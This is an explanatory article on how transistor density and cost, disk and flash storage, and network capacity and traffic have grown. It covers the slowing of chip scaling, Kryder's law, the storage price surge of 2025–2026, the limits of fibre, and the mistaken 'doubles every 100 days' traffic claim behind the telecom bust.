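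Transistors offer smaller gains than before. In its roadmap for 2015 to 2030, IEEE (2016) projected that each node would cut the energy of a switch by about 36% on average, compared with 65% under full Dennard scaling. It also projected a 22% gain in speed per node for circuits without the load of long wires, but only 9% for circuits with the most tightly packed wiring, where signals also have to get through ever thinner wires.

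### Transistor density in 2025 and 2026

Chip makers still pack transistors more densely at each node, but the gains are smaller and take longer to arrive. Even before this slowdown, the area per transistor on Intel's chips shrank by less than the textbook 50% per node. The company's figures for the nodes up to 2012 imply 38%, a shortfall that Flamm attributes mainly to the growing complexity of the wiring. Intel released a new node every two years until 2014, but the next one took five years.

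TSMC's latest node, called N2 or "2-nanometre", went into volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, though no part of its transistors is 2 nanometres long. AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* collects the company's claims for successive nodes. N3E, from late 2023, has 1.3 times the density of N5, which entered production in 2020, and N2 has 1.15 times the density of N3E. Density therefore rose 1.5-fold in about five and a half years, a doubling time of 9.5 years. Doubling every two years would have given an almost sevenfold gain.

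These densities are for an imaginary chip that is 50% logic, 30% fast on-chip memory (SRAM) and 20% analogue circuits, as Tom's Hardware explains. The three parts shrink at different rates. For N2P, a refined version of N2, TSMC gives 1.2 times the logic density of N3E. SRAM did not shrink at all between N5 and N3, according to PC Gamer, and then gained 13% with N2. Analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound and radio, shrink very little. If they stay the same size, the new chip needs

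0.5/1.2 + 0.3/1.13 + 0.2 = 0.88

of the old area. That is a 1.13-fold gain in density, close to the 1.15 that TSMC claims. Even if logic took up no space at all, this chip would still need half its old area. Better logic transistors can therefore do less and less for the density of a whole chip.

TSMC does not plan to return to the old pace. Its A14 node, due in 2028, should have more than 20% higher logic density than N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* gives 20% for the mixed chip and 23% for logic alone, which again implies a doubling time of about ten years. A13 follows in 2029 and makes a chip just 6% smaller than A14 does, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. A16, intended for large processors, supplies power from the back of the chip and offers up to 1.10 times the density of N2P. TSMC had aimed to have A16 ready in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils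 process technology roadmap through 2029* now gives 2027 for volume production. TrendForce reports that C. C. Wei, who heads TSMC, says a node takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume.

Customers also pay for these nodes to get lower power use or higher speed. A chip made on N2P uses 36% less power than one made on N3E at the same speed, or runs 18% faster at the same power.

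### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

*We can still make transistors smaller but not cheaper* (Design & Reuse, 2014), by Zvi Or-Bach, argued that the 28-nanometre node was the last to make transistors cheaper. Or-Bach runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, so he has an interest in alternatives to shrinking transistors. Nine years later, Milind Shah of Google told an engineering conference that the cost per transistor had "stalled at 28 nm" and stayed flat since, which Or-Bach took as confirmation. Shah's chart showed 100 million transistors costing about as much at the newest nodes as at 28 nanometres, or slightly more. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questioned whether this was true.

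It is uncertain whether the cost per transistor has risen, because manufacturers keep their costs secret. In a conference talk reported by Cadence, which sells chip-design software, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said that all the charts showing rising costs came from a single report by the consultancy IBS, and that the report used a model. That weakens the charts, but a manufacturer, which has little reason to invent rising costs, has also reported them. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had gone up at the company's 14-nanometre node and would continue to rise.

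Intel was the main source of evidence for the opposing view, and it published two incompatible histories of its cost per transistor. Flamm read the figures from charts Intel showed investors in 2012 and 2015 and calculated the yearly fall in cost per transistor leading up to each node.

| Node and year of first product | Chart of 2012 | Chart of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm, 2004 | 31.5% | 12.0% |
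| 65 nm, 2006 | 30.1% | 15.6% |
| 45 nm, 2007 | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| 32 nm, 2010 | 17.9% | 14.2% |
| 22 nm, 2012 | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| 14 nm, 2014 | – | 19.2% |

The first chart shows the cost of a transistor falling by a factor of nine between the 90 and 22-nanometre nodes, while the second shows it falling by a factor of just under four. In the first chart, the decline slows after 2007. In the second, it seems to speed up at the end because the earlier rates are so much lower than in the first. Flamm thinks it likely that Intel had changed how it defined the area of a transistor, from the average on real chips to a theoretical figure that leaves out some of the space needed for wiring. Intel also forecast that its next node would cut the cost by another 41%. If that node had arrived in 2017 as planned, the cost would have fallen by 21% a year. It arrived in 2019, which reduces the rate to under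 10% a year even if the cost forecast was right.

Both sides may have been describing their own costs correctly. A factory prints a chip's pattern using a set of masks, which work like stencils. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130-nanometre node in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. A $10 million set adds $2,000 per wafer if a firm makes 5,000 wafers, but $20,000 per wafer if it makes 500, which is at least twice the cost of processing the wafer. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year, so masks added little to the cost of each. For a small firm with a specialised product, moving to the same node could easily make each transistor more expensive.

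Market prices are a useful check on manufacturing costs, although they also depend on competition and profit margins. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s but by 3% a year between 2011 and 2015. Prices of DRAM, the main type of memory chip, fell by about 45% a year in the late 1970s but hardly moved between 2011 and 2016. Both slowdowns would be surprising if manufacturing costs had still been falling by 30% a year.

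The steep decline in cost per transistor had therefore ended by the early 2010s. It is less certain whether the cost has since stayed flat, risen slightly or fallen slowly, and the answer probably differs between high-volume and low-volume chips. TSMC expects its A14 process to improve on N2 in cost as well as density. With 20% more transistors on a wafer, each transistor gets cheaper only if the finished wafer costs less than 20% more.

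### More processors, and more specialised ones

When the clock stalled, transistors were still getting smaller and cheaper, and manufacturers used them to put several cores on each chip. How much this helps depends on the program. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl formulated in the 1960s, gives the limit. If a share p of the work has to run one step after another and n cores divide the rest, the program runs faster by a factor of

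1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If 10% of a program's work can't be split across cores, two cores make the program 1.8 times as fast, and sixteen make it 6.4 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size, but people with more cores often take on bigger tasks, such as searching more documents or simulating the weather on a finer grid. If the part of the task that cores can share grows with the number of cores while the sequential part stays fixed, n cores do p + (1 − p) × n times as much work in the same time, so sixteen cores do 14.5 times as much. This is Gustafson's law, and Denning and Lewis use it to explain why large computers kept improving. The test results show a modest version of the effect on desktop processors. After 2005, performance grew by about 25% a year with several copies of the programs running at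 once, against 17% with a single copy.

Heat also limits the use of extra cores. If voltage and clock speed stay the same at the next node, each transistor uses about 30% less power, but twice as many fit in the same area, so power per unit of area rises by about 40%. After two such nodes, only half the chip can run at full speed at once. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon, and one model from the early 2010s projected that it could reach 50% of the chip by 2018.

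If part of a chip has to be idle anyway, designers may as well fill it with circuits for particular jobs, such as decoding video, and switch each on when needed. These circuits also save energy, because a general processor uses much of its power to fetch instructions and move data, and a specialized circuit can skip most of that.

Graphics processors take this further. They have thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to different data, originally the pixels of an image. They are equally suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is the main work in training and running today's AI models. The product of two 1,000-by-1,000 tables has a million entries, and each can be computed independently of the others. Performance on this kind of work kept rising fast after single processors had stalled, sometimes without a new node. Nvidia and AMD kept their graphics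 chips on the 28-nanometre node from 2011 to 2016 and skipped the next one.

Specialisation also has a limit, similar to the one Moore saw for circuit cleverness in 1975. A task can move from a general processor to a specialised one only once. After that, designers can still improve the circuit and use simpler arithmetic, but the chip depends on the same gains in density, energy efficiency and cost as any other chip.

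## How fast did data storage grow, and what changed its rate?

Magnetic disks improved as fast as chips for half a century, using different physical methods. Areal density, the number of bits stored per unit of disk surface, grew by 41% a year between 1957 and 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *2014*. The Computer History Museum's *2015* gives the same rate for the number of transistors on the largest processors from 1971 to 2015. But disk growth was uneven, with two long periods of slower growth and a burst at almost 70% a year. Since 2014, density has grown by only about 7% a year.

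### How a disk stores a bit

A hard disk drive contains one or more platters, round plates with a thin magnetic film on each side. The platters spin under heads, tiny devices at the ends of movable arms. A head writes a bit by magnetising a small patch of the film in one of two directions, which stand for zero and one. It reads the bit by sensing the patch's magnetic field as the patch passes. White, writing for the American Physical Society in 2001, described a head 5 nanometres from a surface moving at 40 metres per second.

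The patches lie along circular tracks, so areal density is the number of bits per inch of track times the number of tracks per inch. The first disk drive, IBM's RAMAC of 1956, had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. IBM's 3330 of 1971 had 4,040 bits per inch and 192 tracks per inch, or about 780,000 bits per square inch.

A platter, its heads and its motor cost about the same however many bits the platter holds, so doubling the density roughly halves the price of each byte. Adding platters also raises capacity, but it saves much less per byte because each platter needs its own pair of heads. In the 1990s the price of a megabyte fell about as fast as density rose. If density grows by 60% a year, the matching fall in price is 37.5% a year.

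### Five periods of growth

| Period | Bits per square inch, start to end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 2,000 to 780,000 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 1971–1991 | 780,000 to 132 million | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 1991–2003 | 132 million to 60 billion | 67% | 1.4 years |
| 2003–2014 | 60 billion to 1 trillion | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 2014–2026 | 1 trillion to about 2.2 trillion | 7% | 11 years |

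The 1991 figure comes from StorageNewsletter's *History (1990): MR Read Head HDD Introduced*, and the 2003 figure comes from a talk Khan (2025) gave to storage developers. The 2026 figure is an estimate based on an industry roadmap, which gives a density of 2 trillion bits per square inch for a 40-terabyte (40,000-gigabyte) drive, and on the largest current drives, which hold 44 terabytes.

Disk storage density grew quickly for the first fifteen years, then more slowly as engineers refined an existing design. Histories of the disk, including one by Tom's Hardware, often give a single rate of 25% a year for the whole period before 1991. At that rate, density would have reached only about 5 million bits per square inch in 1991, when the actual figure was 26 times as high.

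The next burst of growth began with a better way to read data. Early heads used one coil for both writing and reading (*Hitachi's Overseas Research on Hard Disk Drive*, 2006). A passing magnetized patch induces a small voltage in the coil, and the voltage weakens as the patch shrinks. IBM's magnetoresistive head, introduced at the start of the 1990s, had a separate read sensor whose electrical resistance changes with the magnetic field around it, which let it detect much smaller patches. In 1997 IBM introduced a head based on giant magnetoresistance, a stronger version of the effect that occurs in stacks of layers a few atoms thick. Grochowski and Halem (2003) put growth at 60% a year after the first head and 100% a year after the second.

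Competition between drive makers also increased in the 1990s, and researchers set ambitious targets. In 1990 Mark Kryder, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, set his research centre the goal of storing 4 billion bits per square inch, when products stored about 100 million. The centre reached it in four years. As with the chip makers' roadmap, it is hard to tell how much such a target speeds up work that was already promising.

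Around 2005 manufacturers began to use perpendicular recording, in which the magnetised patches stand upright in the film instead of lying flat. This lets the head apply a stronger field. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* estimates that it could increase density almost tenfold. Density growth did not return to its pace of 2000, however, and in 2006 Hitachi's researchers considered growth of 30 to 40% a year sustainable.

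### Why small magnets forget

Each patch consists of many tiny crystals, or grains, each of which is a magnet. If engineers shrink the patch without shrinking the grains, its edges become ragged and the signal noisy. So the grains have to shrink too, but heat makes small grains lose their magnetic direction.

Turning a grain around takes an energy of K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K depends on the material. Heat supplies random kicks whose typical energy is k_B × T, with T the temperature and k_B a constant of nature. The average time before a grain flips by accident is

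τ = τ₀ × e^(K × V / (k_B × T))

where τ₀ is around a billionth of a second. If the ratio in the exponent is 40, the average grain lasts about 7.5 years. Halving the volume of the grain halves the ratio to 20, and the average grain then lasts half a second. Physicists know this loss of stability as the superparamagnetic effect. According to Fischetti, it caught up with the industry when a bit was 30 nanometres across, and manufacturers responded with perpendicular recording.

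Engineers can compensate for a smaller V by choosing a material with a higher K. But a higher K also makes a grain harder to write to, because it raises the field needed to turn the grain, and the magnetic material in the head limits the field it can produce. Designers want grains that are small, stable and writable, but improving any two of these makes the third worse. Khan calls this the "media trilemma". For perpendicular recording, the IEEE Magnetics Society put the thermal limit near 1 trillion bits per square inch. Seagate, one of the largest disk makers, reached that density with a 6-terabyte drive in 2014.

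### Writing with a laser

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) avoids the conflict by making the material easy to write to only while it is hot. A laser in the head heats a tiny spot on the disk, the head sets the spot's magnetic direction, and the spot cools almost at once. At normal temperature, the material is far too stable for that direction to flip by accident.

Seagate was already working on HAMR in 2005. In December 2015, Slashdot's *HAMR Hard Disk Drives Postponed To 2018* reported that the technology was still too unreliable for mass production and that earlier launch dates had also been missed. Customers were still waiting in 2020. The laboratory project took about nineteen years to become a product line. In January 2024, Seagate unveiled a HAMR platform for data-centre drives of 30 terabytes and more, according to Slashdot's *30TB Hard Drives Are Nearly Here*.

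In the meantime, manufacturers relied on lesser improvements. They overlapped the tracks like roof shingles, which works because a head can read a narrower track than it can write. But rewriting one track damages its neighbour, so these drives suit data that is written in sequence and rarely changed. Manufacturers also filled drives with helium, which let them fit more platters. The largest drives grew from 6 terabytes in 2014 to about 20 in 2020, but part of this growth came from extra platters, which make a drive more expensive.

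Storage density is expected to grow more slowly with HAMR than it did in the disk's past. In October 2024, Slashdot's *60TB Hard Drives Arriving in 2028, According To Industry Roadmap* reported that the engineering body IEEE expected more than 10 trillion bits per square inch by 2037. A year later, Khan's timetable had density reaching 4 trillion in 2028, 6 trillion in 2032, 8 trillion in 2036 and 10 trillion not until 2040. This growth is linear, so the yearly rate falls from 11% to under 6%.

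### Kryder's law

By 2005 Kryder was Seagate's chief technology officer, and a Scientific American profile of him, *Kryder's Law*, gave disk storage a counterpart to Moore's law. The article contains no formula, but it reports that disk density had grown 50-million-fold since 1956, and 1,000-fold "inside of a decade and a half". A 1,000-fold gain in fifteen years means density doubled about every 18 months.

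Other writers supplied the missing rule but disagreed about how fast density doubles. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) gives 1,000-fold growth every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months. Khan gives 18 months, and The Register (2014) wrote that density more than doubles every two years. Over fifteen years, doubling every 13 months gives about 15,000-fold growth, every 18 months gives 1,000-fold, and every two years gives 180-fold. Network Computing remarked that the industry had not "come close" to the 13-month rate, but Scientific American had never claimed that rate.

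The name "Kryder's law" was also coined after growth had slowed. Density rose from 60 billion bits per square inch in 2003 to the 110 billion that Seagate was shipping in 2005. That was 35% a year, about half the rate of the preceding twelve years. Kryder expected density to reach a trillion bits per square inch in about six more years, but it took nine.

### A forecast for 2020

In 2009 Kryder, who had returned to Carnegie Mellon, and his student Chang Soo Kim examined whether any new kind of memory could displace disks by 2020. *After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) assumed that areal density would continue to grow by about 40% a year. At that rate, according to the abstract, a 2.5-inch drive, the size used in laptops, would hold about 40 terabytes on two platters and cost about $40 by 2020.

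*What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report for which Kryder gave an interview, describes a drive of just over 14 terabytes at the same price. Neither capacity quite matches the assumed growth of 40% a year. Two such platters held about 0.6 terabytes in 2009, and eleven years at that rate would have raised this 40-fold, to 24 terabytes.

VL Canada's *Seagate BarraCuda Mobile Hard Drive 2TB*, a retailer's page with Seagate's product description, shows that buyers could get up to 2 terabytes in the thin format, which has room for two platters, and up to 5 terabytes in a version twice as thick. Disks in general cost about $27 per terabyte in late 2020.

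| | Capacity on two platters | Price per terabyte | Capacity too high by | Price too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the paper | 40 TB | $1.00 | 20-fold | 27-fold |
| News report | 14 TB | $2.86 | 7-fold | 9-fold |
| On sale in 2020 | 2 TB | about $27 | – | – |

The largest data-centre drives of 2020 held around 20 terabytes, according to TechTarget's *Enterprise HDDs hit 20 TB, boost throughput in 2020*, which was half of what the abstract projected for a laptop drive. The two-platter drive had improved by about 12% a year since 2009 instead of the assumed 40%. The 20-fold gap equals nearly nine years of progress at that assumed pace, in a forecast that covered eleven years.

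Kryder and Kim assumed the 40% rate rather than predicting it, at a time when perpendicular recording was approaching its thermal limit and HAMR was unproven. They correctly concluded that disks would still be cheaper per terabyte than any rival in 2020, although neither disks nor flash memory followed the forecast. They had expected flash to hit technical limits before then, which it did not.

### Flash memory

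Flash memory stores bits as electric charge trapped in transistors and keeps them when the power is off. A solid-state drive (SSD) is built from flash chips and has no moving parts, so it finds data much faster than a disk, which has to move an arm and wait for the platter to turn. Flash is also small and survives being dropped.

In 2005 Kryder thought that tiny disks would push flash out of portable devices, and that the average American would soon own 10 to 20 disk drives. Flash replaced the small disks instead, and The Register judged that Scientific American had got this "spectacularly wrong". A phone or music player needs limited storage, so once flash could supply enough at a tolerable price, the disk's lower price per byte was no longer much of an advantage.

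Kryder and Kim expected flash to stall because its density depended on how finely chip makers could print transistors. Manufacturers avoided the limit by stacking memory cells in layers. Stacked cells can even be larger than the old flat ones and hold more charge, according to StorageNewsletter.

Stacking brings diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of silicon costs $100 to prepare and each layer of cells adds $1. The cost per layer, including its share of the preparation, is $3 with 50 layers, $2 with 100, $1.50 with 200 and $1.25 with 400. The first doubling cuts the cost per bit by a third and the last by a sixth, and the cost per layer never falls below $1. StorageNewsletter reports that the savings from extra layers are becoming less noticeable.

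The other method is to store more bits in each cell. Storing three bits requires 8 levels of charge, and storing four requires 16. The fourth bit raises capacity by a third but doubles the number of levels, so the cell becomes slower and wears out sooner.

| Year | Disk, per terabyte | Flash, per terabyte | Flash compared with disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $200 | nearly $2,000 | nearly 10 times |
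| 2020 | $27 | about $110 | about 4 times |

These rough prices imply that a dollar bought 20% more disk storage and 30% more flash each year. At those rates, a dollar would have bought as much flash as disk storage by the late 2030s. *QLC Flash HAMRs HDD* (Floyer, 2021) forecast that consumer SSDs would be cheaper per terabyte than disks by 2026. For that to happen, the price gap would have had to shrink more than three times as fast as it had since 2009. In February 2026, T3's *Western Digital's entire 2026 hard drive stock already sold out* still described SSDs as substantially more expensive than disks.

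Switching from disk to flash in 2009 would have raised the price per byte tenfold, so flash does not fit the pattern in which a new method takes over and continues the same trend when progress in the old one levels off. People paid the higher price for flash's speed and small size, but kept their bulk data on disks.

### Prices turn upwards

Storage prices rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. By June 2026, the contract prices that computer makers pay for large orders of hard disks had risen for five quarters in a row, and the increases were getting larger, according to TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), which cited the newspaper Nikkei.

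The main cause was the building of data centres for AI. By late 2025 buyers of data-centre disks faced waits of more than two years, according to Kundu's *Data centers are now hoarding SSDs as hard drive supplies dry up*. Many AI firms bought SSDs with four bits per cell instead, so the shortage spread to flash. Average disk prices rose 46% between September 2025 and January 2026, according to Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices*. By then Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, had sold nearly all the drives it could make in 2026.

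Ordinary buyers paid for this as well. By September, external disks had more than doubled in price in under a year (Brosdahl, 2026, *External Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled in Under a Year*). The same month, *The Rise In Drive Prices Is Being Driven By AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that prices had doubled for both disks and SSDs. In November, *How Long Could HDDs And SSDs Remain Expensive?* (Fisher, 2026) still described prices as inflated.

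The price of working memory, or DRAM, rose even faster. Kundu reported an increase of nearly 50% within weeks in late 2025. The market researcher TrendForce then forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and that PC memory prices would more than double. Both increases would be records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’*.

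The technology did not get worse while prices rose. Seagate began shipping its 44-terabyte drives in March 2026, during the increase. Density affects the cost of making each byte of storage, but when factories are full, the price depends on how much the most eager buyer will pay.

Slow density growth probably made the shortage worse. Seagate's chief commercial officer, Ban-Seng Teh, said that demand for storage was growing by around 25% a year, while his team had once expected less than 20%. If density grows by 7% a year, manufacturers need to produce about 17% more disk surface each year to meet 25% growth in demand. In the 1990s, when density grew by more than 60% a year, they could have met the same growth in demand with less surface each year.

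One year of sharply rising prices can put storage several years behind its trend. Suppose a dollar buys 20% more storage each year, as it did with disks from 2009 to 2020, and the price then doubles within a year. The doubling cancels 3.8 years of progress. Because the price should have fallen that year, it ends up 4.8 years behind the trend, and it stays behind even if the old rate of decline resumes. Over eleven years at 20% and one such year, the growth in storage per dollar averages less than 12% a year.

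It is unclear whether prices will return to their old trend. Gluts followed earlier storage shortages, and analysts cited in Gamereactor's *Hard drive supply shortages will get even worse* expect some improvement in 2027. Teh called the higher prices "the new normal", though he works for a company that profits from them.

The growth rate of storage affects how much it costs to keep data for decades. An archive replaces its disks every few years, and its planners count on each replacement being cheaper than the last. If storage costs c in the first year and the cost falls by a fraction d every year after that, the total cost of keeping the data forever, ignoring interest, is c/d, or infinite if prices stop falling. At Kryder and Kim's 40% growth, d is 0.29 and the total is 3.5 times the first year's cost. At the 20% growth that disks actually had, it is 6 times.

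## How fast did networks grow, and why did traffic forecasts go wrong?

Network links, like chips and disks, grew roughly exponentially for decades, but in the late 1990s many of the people who paid for them relied on a growth rate that was far off. They confused quantities that grow at very different rates. The table lists four of these: the speed of a home connection, the capacity of one optical fibre, total internet traffic and the number of people online. A backbone is a network of long-distance links that joins smaller networks together.

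| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest home connections | 1984–2019 | about 50% | 1.7 years |
| One fibre, laboratory records | 1996–2001 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| One fibre, laboratory records | 2001–2011 | 26% | 3 years |
| One fibre, laboratory records | 2011–2024 | 11% | 6.5 years |
| Traffic on US backbones | 1990–94 and 1997–2000 | about 100% | 1 year |
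| Traffic on US backbones | 1995–96 | about 860% | 3.7 months |
| World traffic on fixed connections | 2021–2025 | 16% | 4.7 years |
| People online | 2005–2026 | 9% | 8 years |

### Connections at home

In 1998 Jakob Nielsen, a web usability consultant, proposed that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. According to CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019), he started with a 1984 modem that sent 300 bits per second over a telephone line, measured growth of 53% a year up to 1998, and rounded down. He then measured growth of 49% a year over the next decade.

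At 50% growth a year, a speed of 300 bits per second in 1984 becomes about 440 megabits per second in 2019. *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* (Knittle, 2016) suggests that the fastest services on sale might have grown by closer to 60% a year. That would give 4.2 gigabits per second by 2019, almost ten times as much. Nielsen's law therefore describes the long-term trend well but predicts the speed in any particular year only roughly.

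Nielsen's law also describes the fastest connections, whose full capacity few people need. In high-income countries, the average fixed connection carried 505 gigabytes a month in 2025, according to the ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025). The ITU, or International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Spread evenly over the month, 505 gigabytes is about 1.5 megabits per second, or 0.15% of a one-gigabit line's capacity. People buy fast lines to avoid waiting, even if most of the capacity goes unused. Telecompetitor, a trade publication, describes a forecast whose author accepts Nielsen's record since 1983 but thinks the industry is wrong to expect the same growth "with no end in sight".

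Phil Edholm, of the equipment maker Nortel, proposed a broader rule. Edholm's law says that wired, mobile and short-range wireless speeds all double about every 18 months, with the slower kinds following the faster ones at a predictable lag. Ethernet, the usual technology for wired local networks, kept to this pace from 1995 to 2010, as its fastest standard went from 100 megabits to 100 gigabits per second, or ten doublings in fifteen years. Growth then slowed to three doublings in the fourteen years to the 800-gigabit standard of 2024.

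### More light through one fibre

An optical fibre is a hair-thin strand of glass that carries data as laser light. Only about 1% of the light is left after 100 kilometres, so until around 1990 long links had stations along the way that turned the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on with another laser. Each station handled a single stream of data.

Optical amplifiers removed this bottleneck. They contain a short piece of fibre with traces of the element erbium, which a separate laser supplies with energy. The erbium strengthens any light passing through within a certain band of wavelengths, so one amplifier can serve many streams at once.

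Engineers could then send many wavelengths through the same fibre, each carrying its own data. The industry underestimated how many it would need. Around 1990, carriers and equipment makers argued that one wavelength carrying at most 10 gigabits per second would be enough, as Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) recall in *Growth of the Internet*. Around 1995, the conventional wisdom was that eight wavelengths would be enough for the foreseeable future. At 10 gigabits per second each, eight wavelengths carry 80 gigabits per second, and modern systems carry several hundred times as much.

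The third improvement was denser coding. Early systems switched the light on and off, so each pulse carried one bit. Later ones vary both the strength of the light wave and its phase, the position of its peaks and troughs. A receiver that can distinguish 16 combinations gets four bits from each pulse. Light also has two polarisations, or directions of vibration, and each can carry its own signal, so a pulse can carry eight bits. As in flash memory, every extra bit doubles the number of states the equipment has to tell apart.

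Noise limits how far this can go. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1948 how much data a noisy channel can carry without errors. For a fibre with two polarisations, the capacity is

C = 2 × B × log₂(1 + S)

where B is the width of the frequency band and S is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Ordinary amplifiers cover a band of about 5 trillion hertz. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, C is about 67 trillion bits (terabits) per second. Doubling S raises this by only 15%, because capacity grows with the logarithm of S.

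Nor can engineers raise S indefinitely by turning up the lasers. Strong light slightly changes the optical properties of the glass, so each signal distorts itself and its neighbours. Physicists call this nonlinearity. The distortion grows roughly with the cube of the signal power P, which gives

S = P / (N + a × P³)

where N is the noise from the amplifiers and a depends on the fibre and the length of the link. S is highest when the distortion equals half the amplifier noise, and beyond that point more power makes the signal worse. Quieter amplifiers help a little. Halving N raises the best value of S by a factor of 1.6, which in the example above adds 10% to the capacity.

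Laboratory records for a single core, the part of the fibre that carries the light, reflect this limit. Researchers sent about 1 terabit per second through one fibre in 1996, 10 in 2001, 100 in 2011 and 400 in 2024. The second tenfold gain took ten years, twice as long as the first. The latest record relied mainly on wavelengths outside the usual band, which need other types of amplifier. The experiments covered different distances, so the growth rates are approximate, but the differences in distance can't explain such a large slowdown.

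Further growth has to come mostly from using more glass, either with several cores in one fibre or with more fibres in one cable. A new wavelength could share the existing amplifiers, but each new fibre needs its own, and each new core needs its own share of amplification. Doubling capacity therefore costs closer to twice as much. Adding platters to a disk drive has the same drawback. Undersea cables are also limited by power, because all their amplifiers run on electricity that the operator feeds in from the shore.

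### Traffic that "doubles every 100 days"

Fibre was improving quickly, but many people believed it could not keep up with demand. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce wrote that internet traffic "doubles every 100 days", according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. Others said it doubled every three or four months.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, checked how fast internet traffic was growing. Their first paper, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), estimated that public internet traffic was growing by about 100% a year. The table gives their later estimates for American backbones. The 2001 figure comes from Odlyzko's *Bytes and bits* (2002).

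| December | Terabytes per month | Yearly growth factor since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 1.8–2.3 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | about 2 |

Internet traffic did double every three or four months, but only in 1995 and 1996. Web browsers had become easy enough for the general public, and customers of closed online services such as AOL and CompuServe began to use the internet. The web also replaced short text messages with pages full of pictures. Millions of people made these changes at about the same time, which gave traffic a one-time boost.

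The figures up to 1994 are precise because a single publicly funded backbone carried nearly all the traffic. Commercial operators then took over, and most kept their statistics secret. Coffman and Odlyzko therefore used "doubling" loosely, to mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year. The consulting firm RHK estimated 200% a year. These estimates are all far below the roughly 1,150% a year implied by doubling every 100 days.

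Over four years, the two rates give

- doubling every 100 days: 2^(4 × 365/100) = 2^14.6, or about 24,800-fold growth;
- doubling every year: 2^4, or 16-fold growth.

The faster rate overshoots by a factor of about 1,550. Starting from 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996, it gives 37 million terabytes a month four years later, when the real figure was at most 35,000. That would have been 250 gigabytes a month for each of the roughly 150 million Americans online, about as much as an average fixed connection in low- and middle-income countries carried in 2025. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that most people in 2000 still used modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second, typically for less than an hour a day. A modem running at full speed day and night could have moved about 9 gigabytes in a month.

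### Where the number came from

The Department of Commerce cited UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom that ran the largest backbone. The department relied on a paper by the software firm Inktomi, which credited the number to Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not the traffic of the whole internet, according to *off-topic*, a message that Odlyzko (2010) posted to a mailing list for network engineers. In a 1998 talk, Sidgmore said that UUNET was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When the engineer Bob Lucky asked him about traffic afterward, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither man seems to have noticed. Jessica Yu, who took part in the same mailing list discussion, remembered the number as a measurement of UUNET's traffic over a limited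 period, so in both accounts it described only UUNET.

In a talk in 2000, O'Dell measured capacity by adding up each link's bandwidth times its length. That total rises when a company extends its network to new places, even if no customer sends more data. Capacity can also grow much faster than traffic on a single link. Odlyzko found that on the line between the United States and Switzerland's academic network, traffic grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic grew about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the link ended up about a fifth as full as before.

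When Britain's academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity from 45 to 90 megabits per second in 1998, its daily traffic rose by less than a third, according to totals that Coffman and Odlyzko looked up. The network had announced that afternoon use was already above 80 megabits per second, which seemed to confirm the common argument that users would fill any new link at once. But that figure described the busiest moments, and readers could easily take it for the average.

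### From a number to a bust

Companies used the fast growth rate to justify building networks. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the US fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years. According to Neowin, more than a dozen companies built expensive networks because of the belief in such growth.

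Telecom shares crashed in 2000 because investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction was far larger than demand. Coffman and Odlyzko found no sign of the sudden slowdown in traffic that some analysts blamed. The traffic of Telstra, Australia's dominant carrier, had almost exactly doubled every year since 1997. Yearly doubling could not fill networks that their owners had planned for twelvefold growth.

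Even a company with the right forecast could fail. Global Crossing, which laid a cable across the Atlantic, assumed demand would double each year. It expected rivals to have trouble getting undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but many of them got what they needed, encouraged by the mistaken belief that demand was growing faster. Much of the fibre from those years probably never carried any data, because better fibre came on the market first. The bust also had causes other than the wrong growth rate. WorldCom, for example, went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud came to light.

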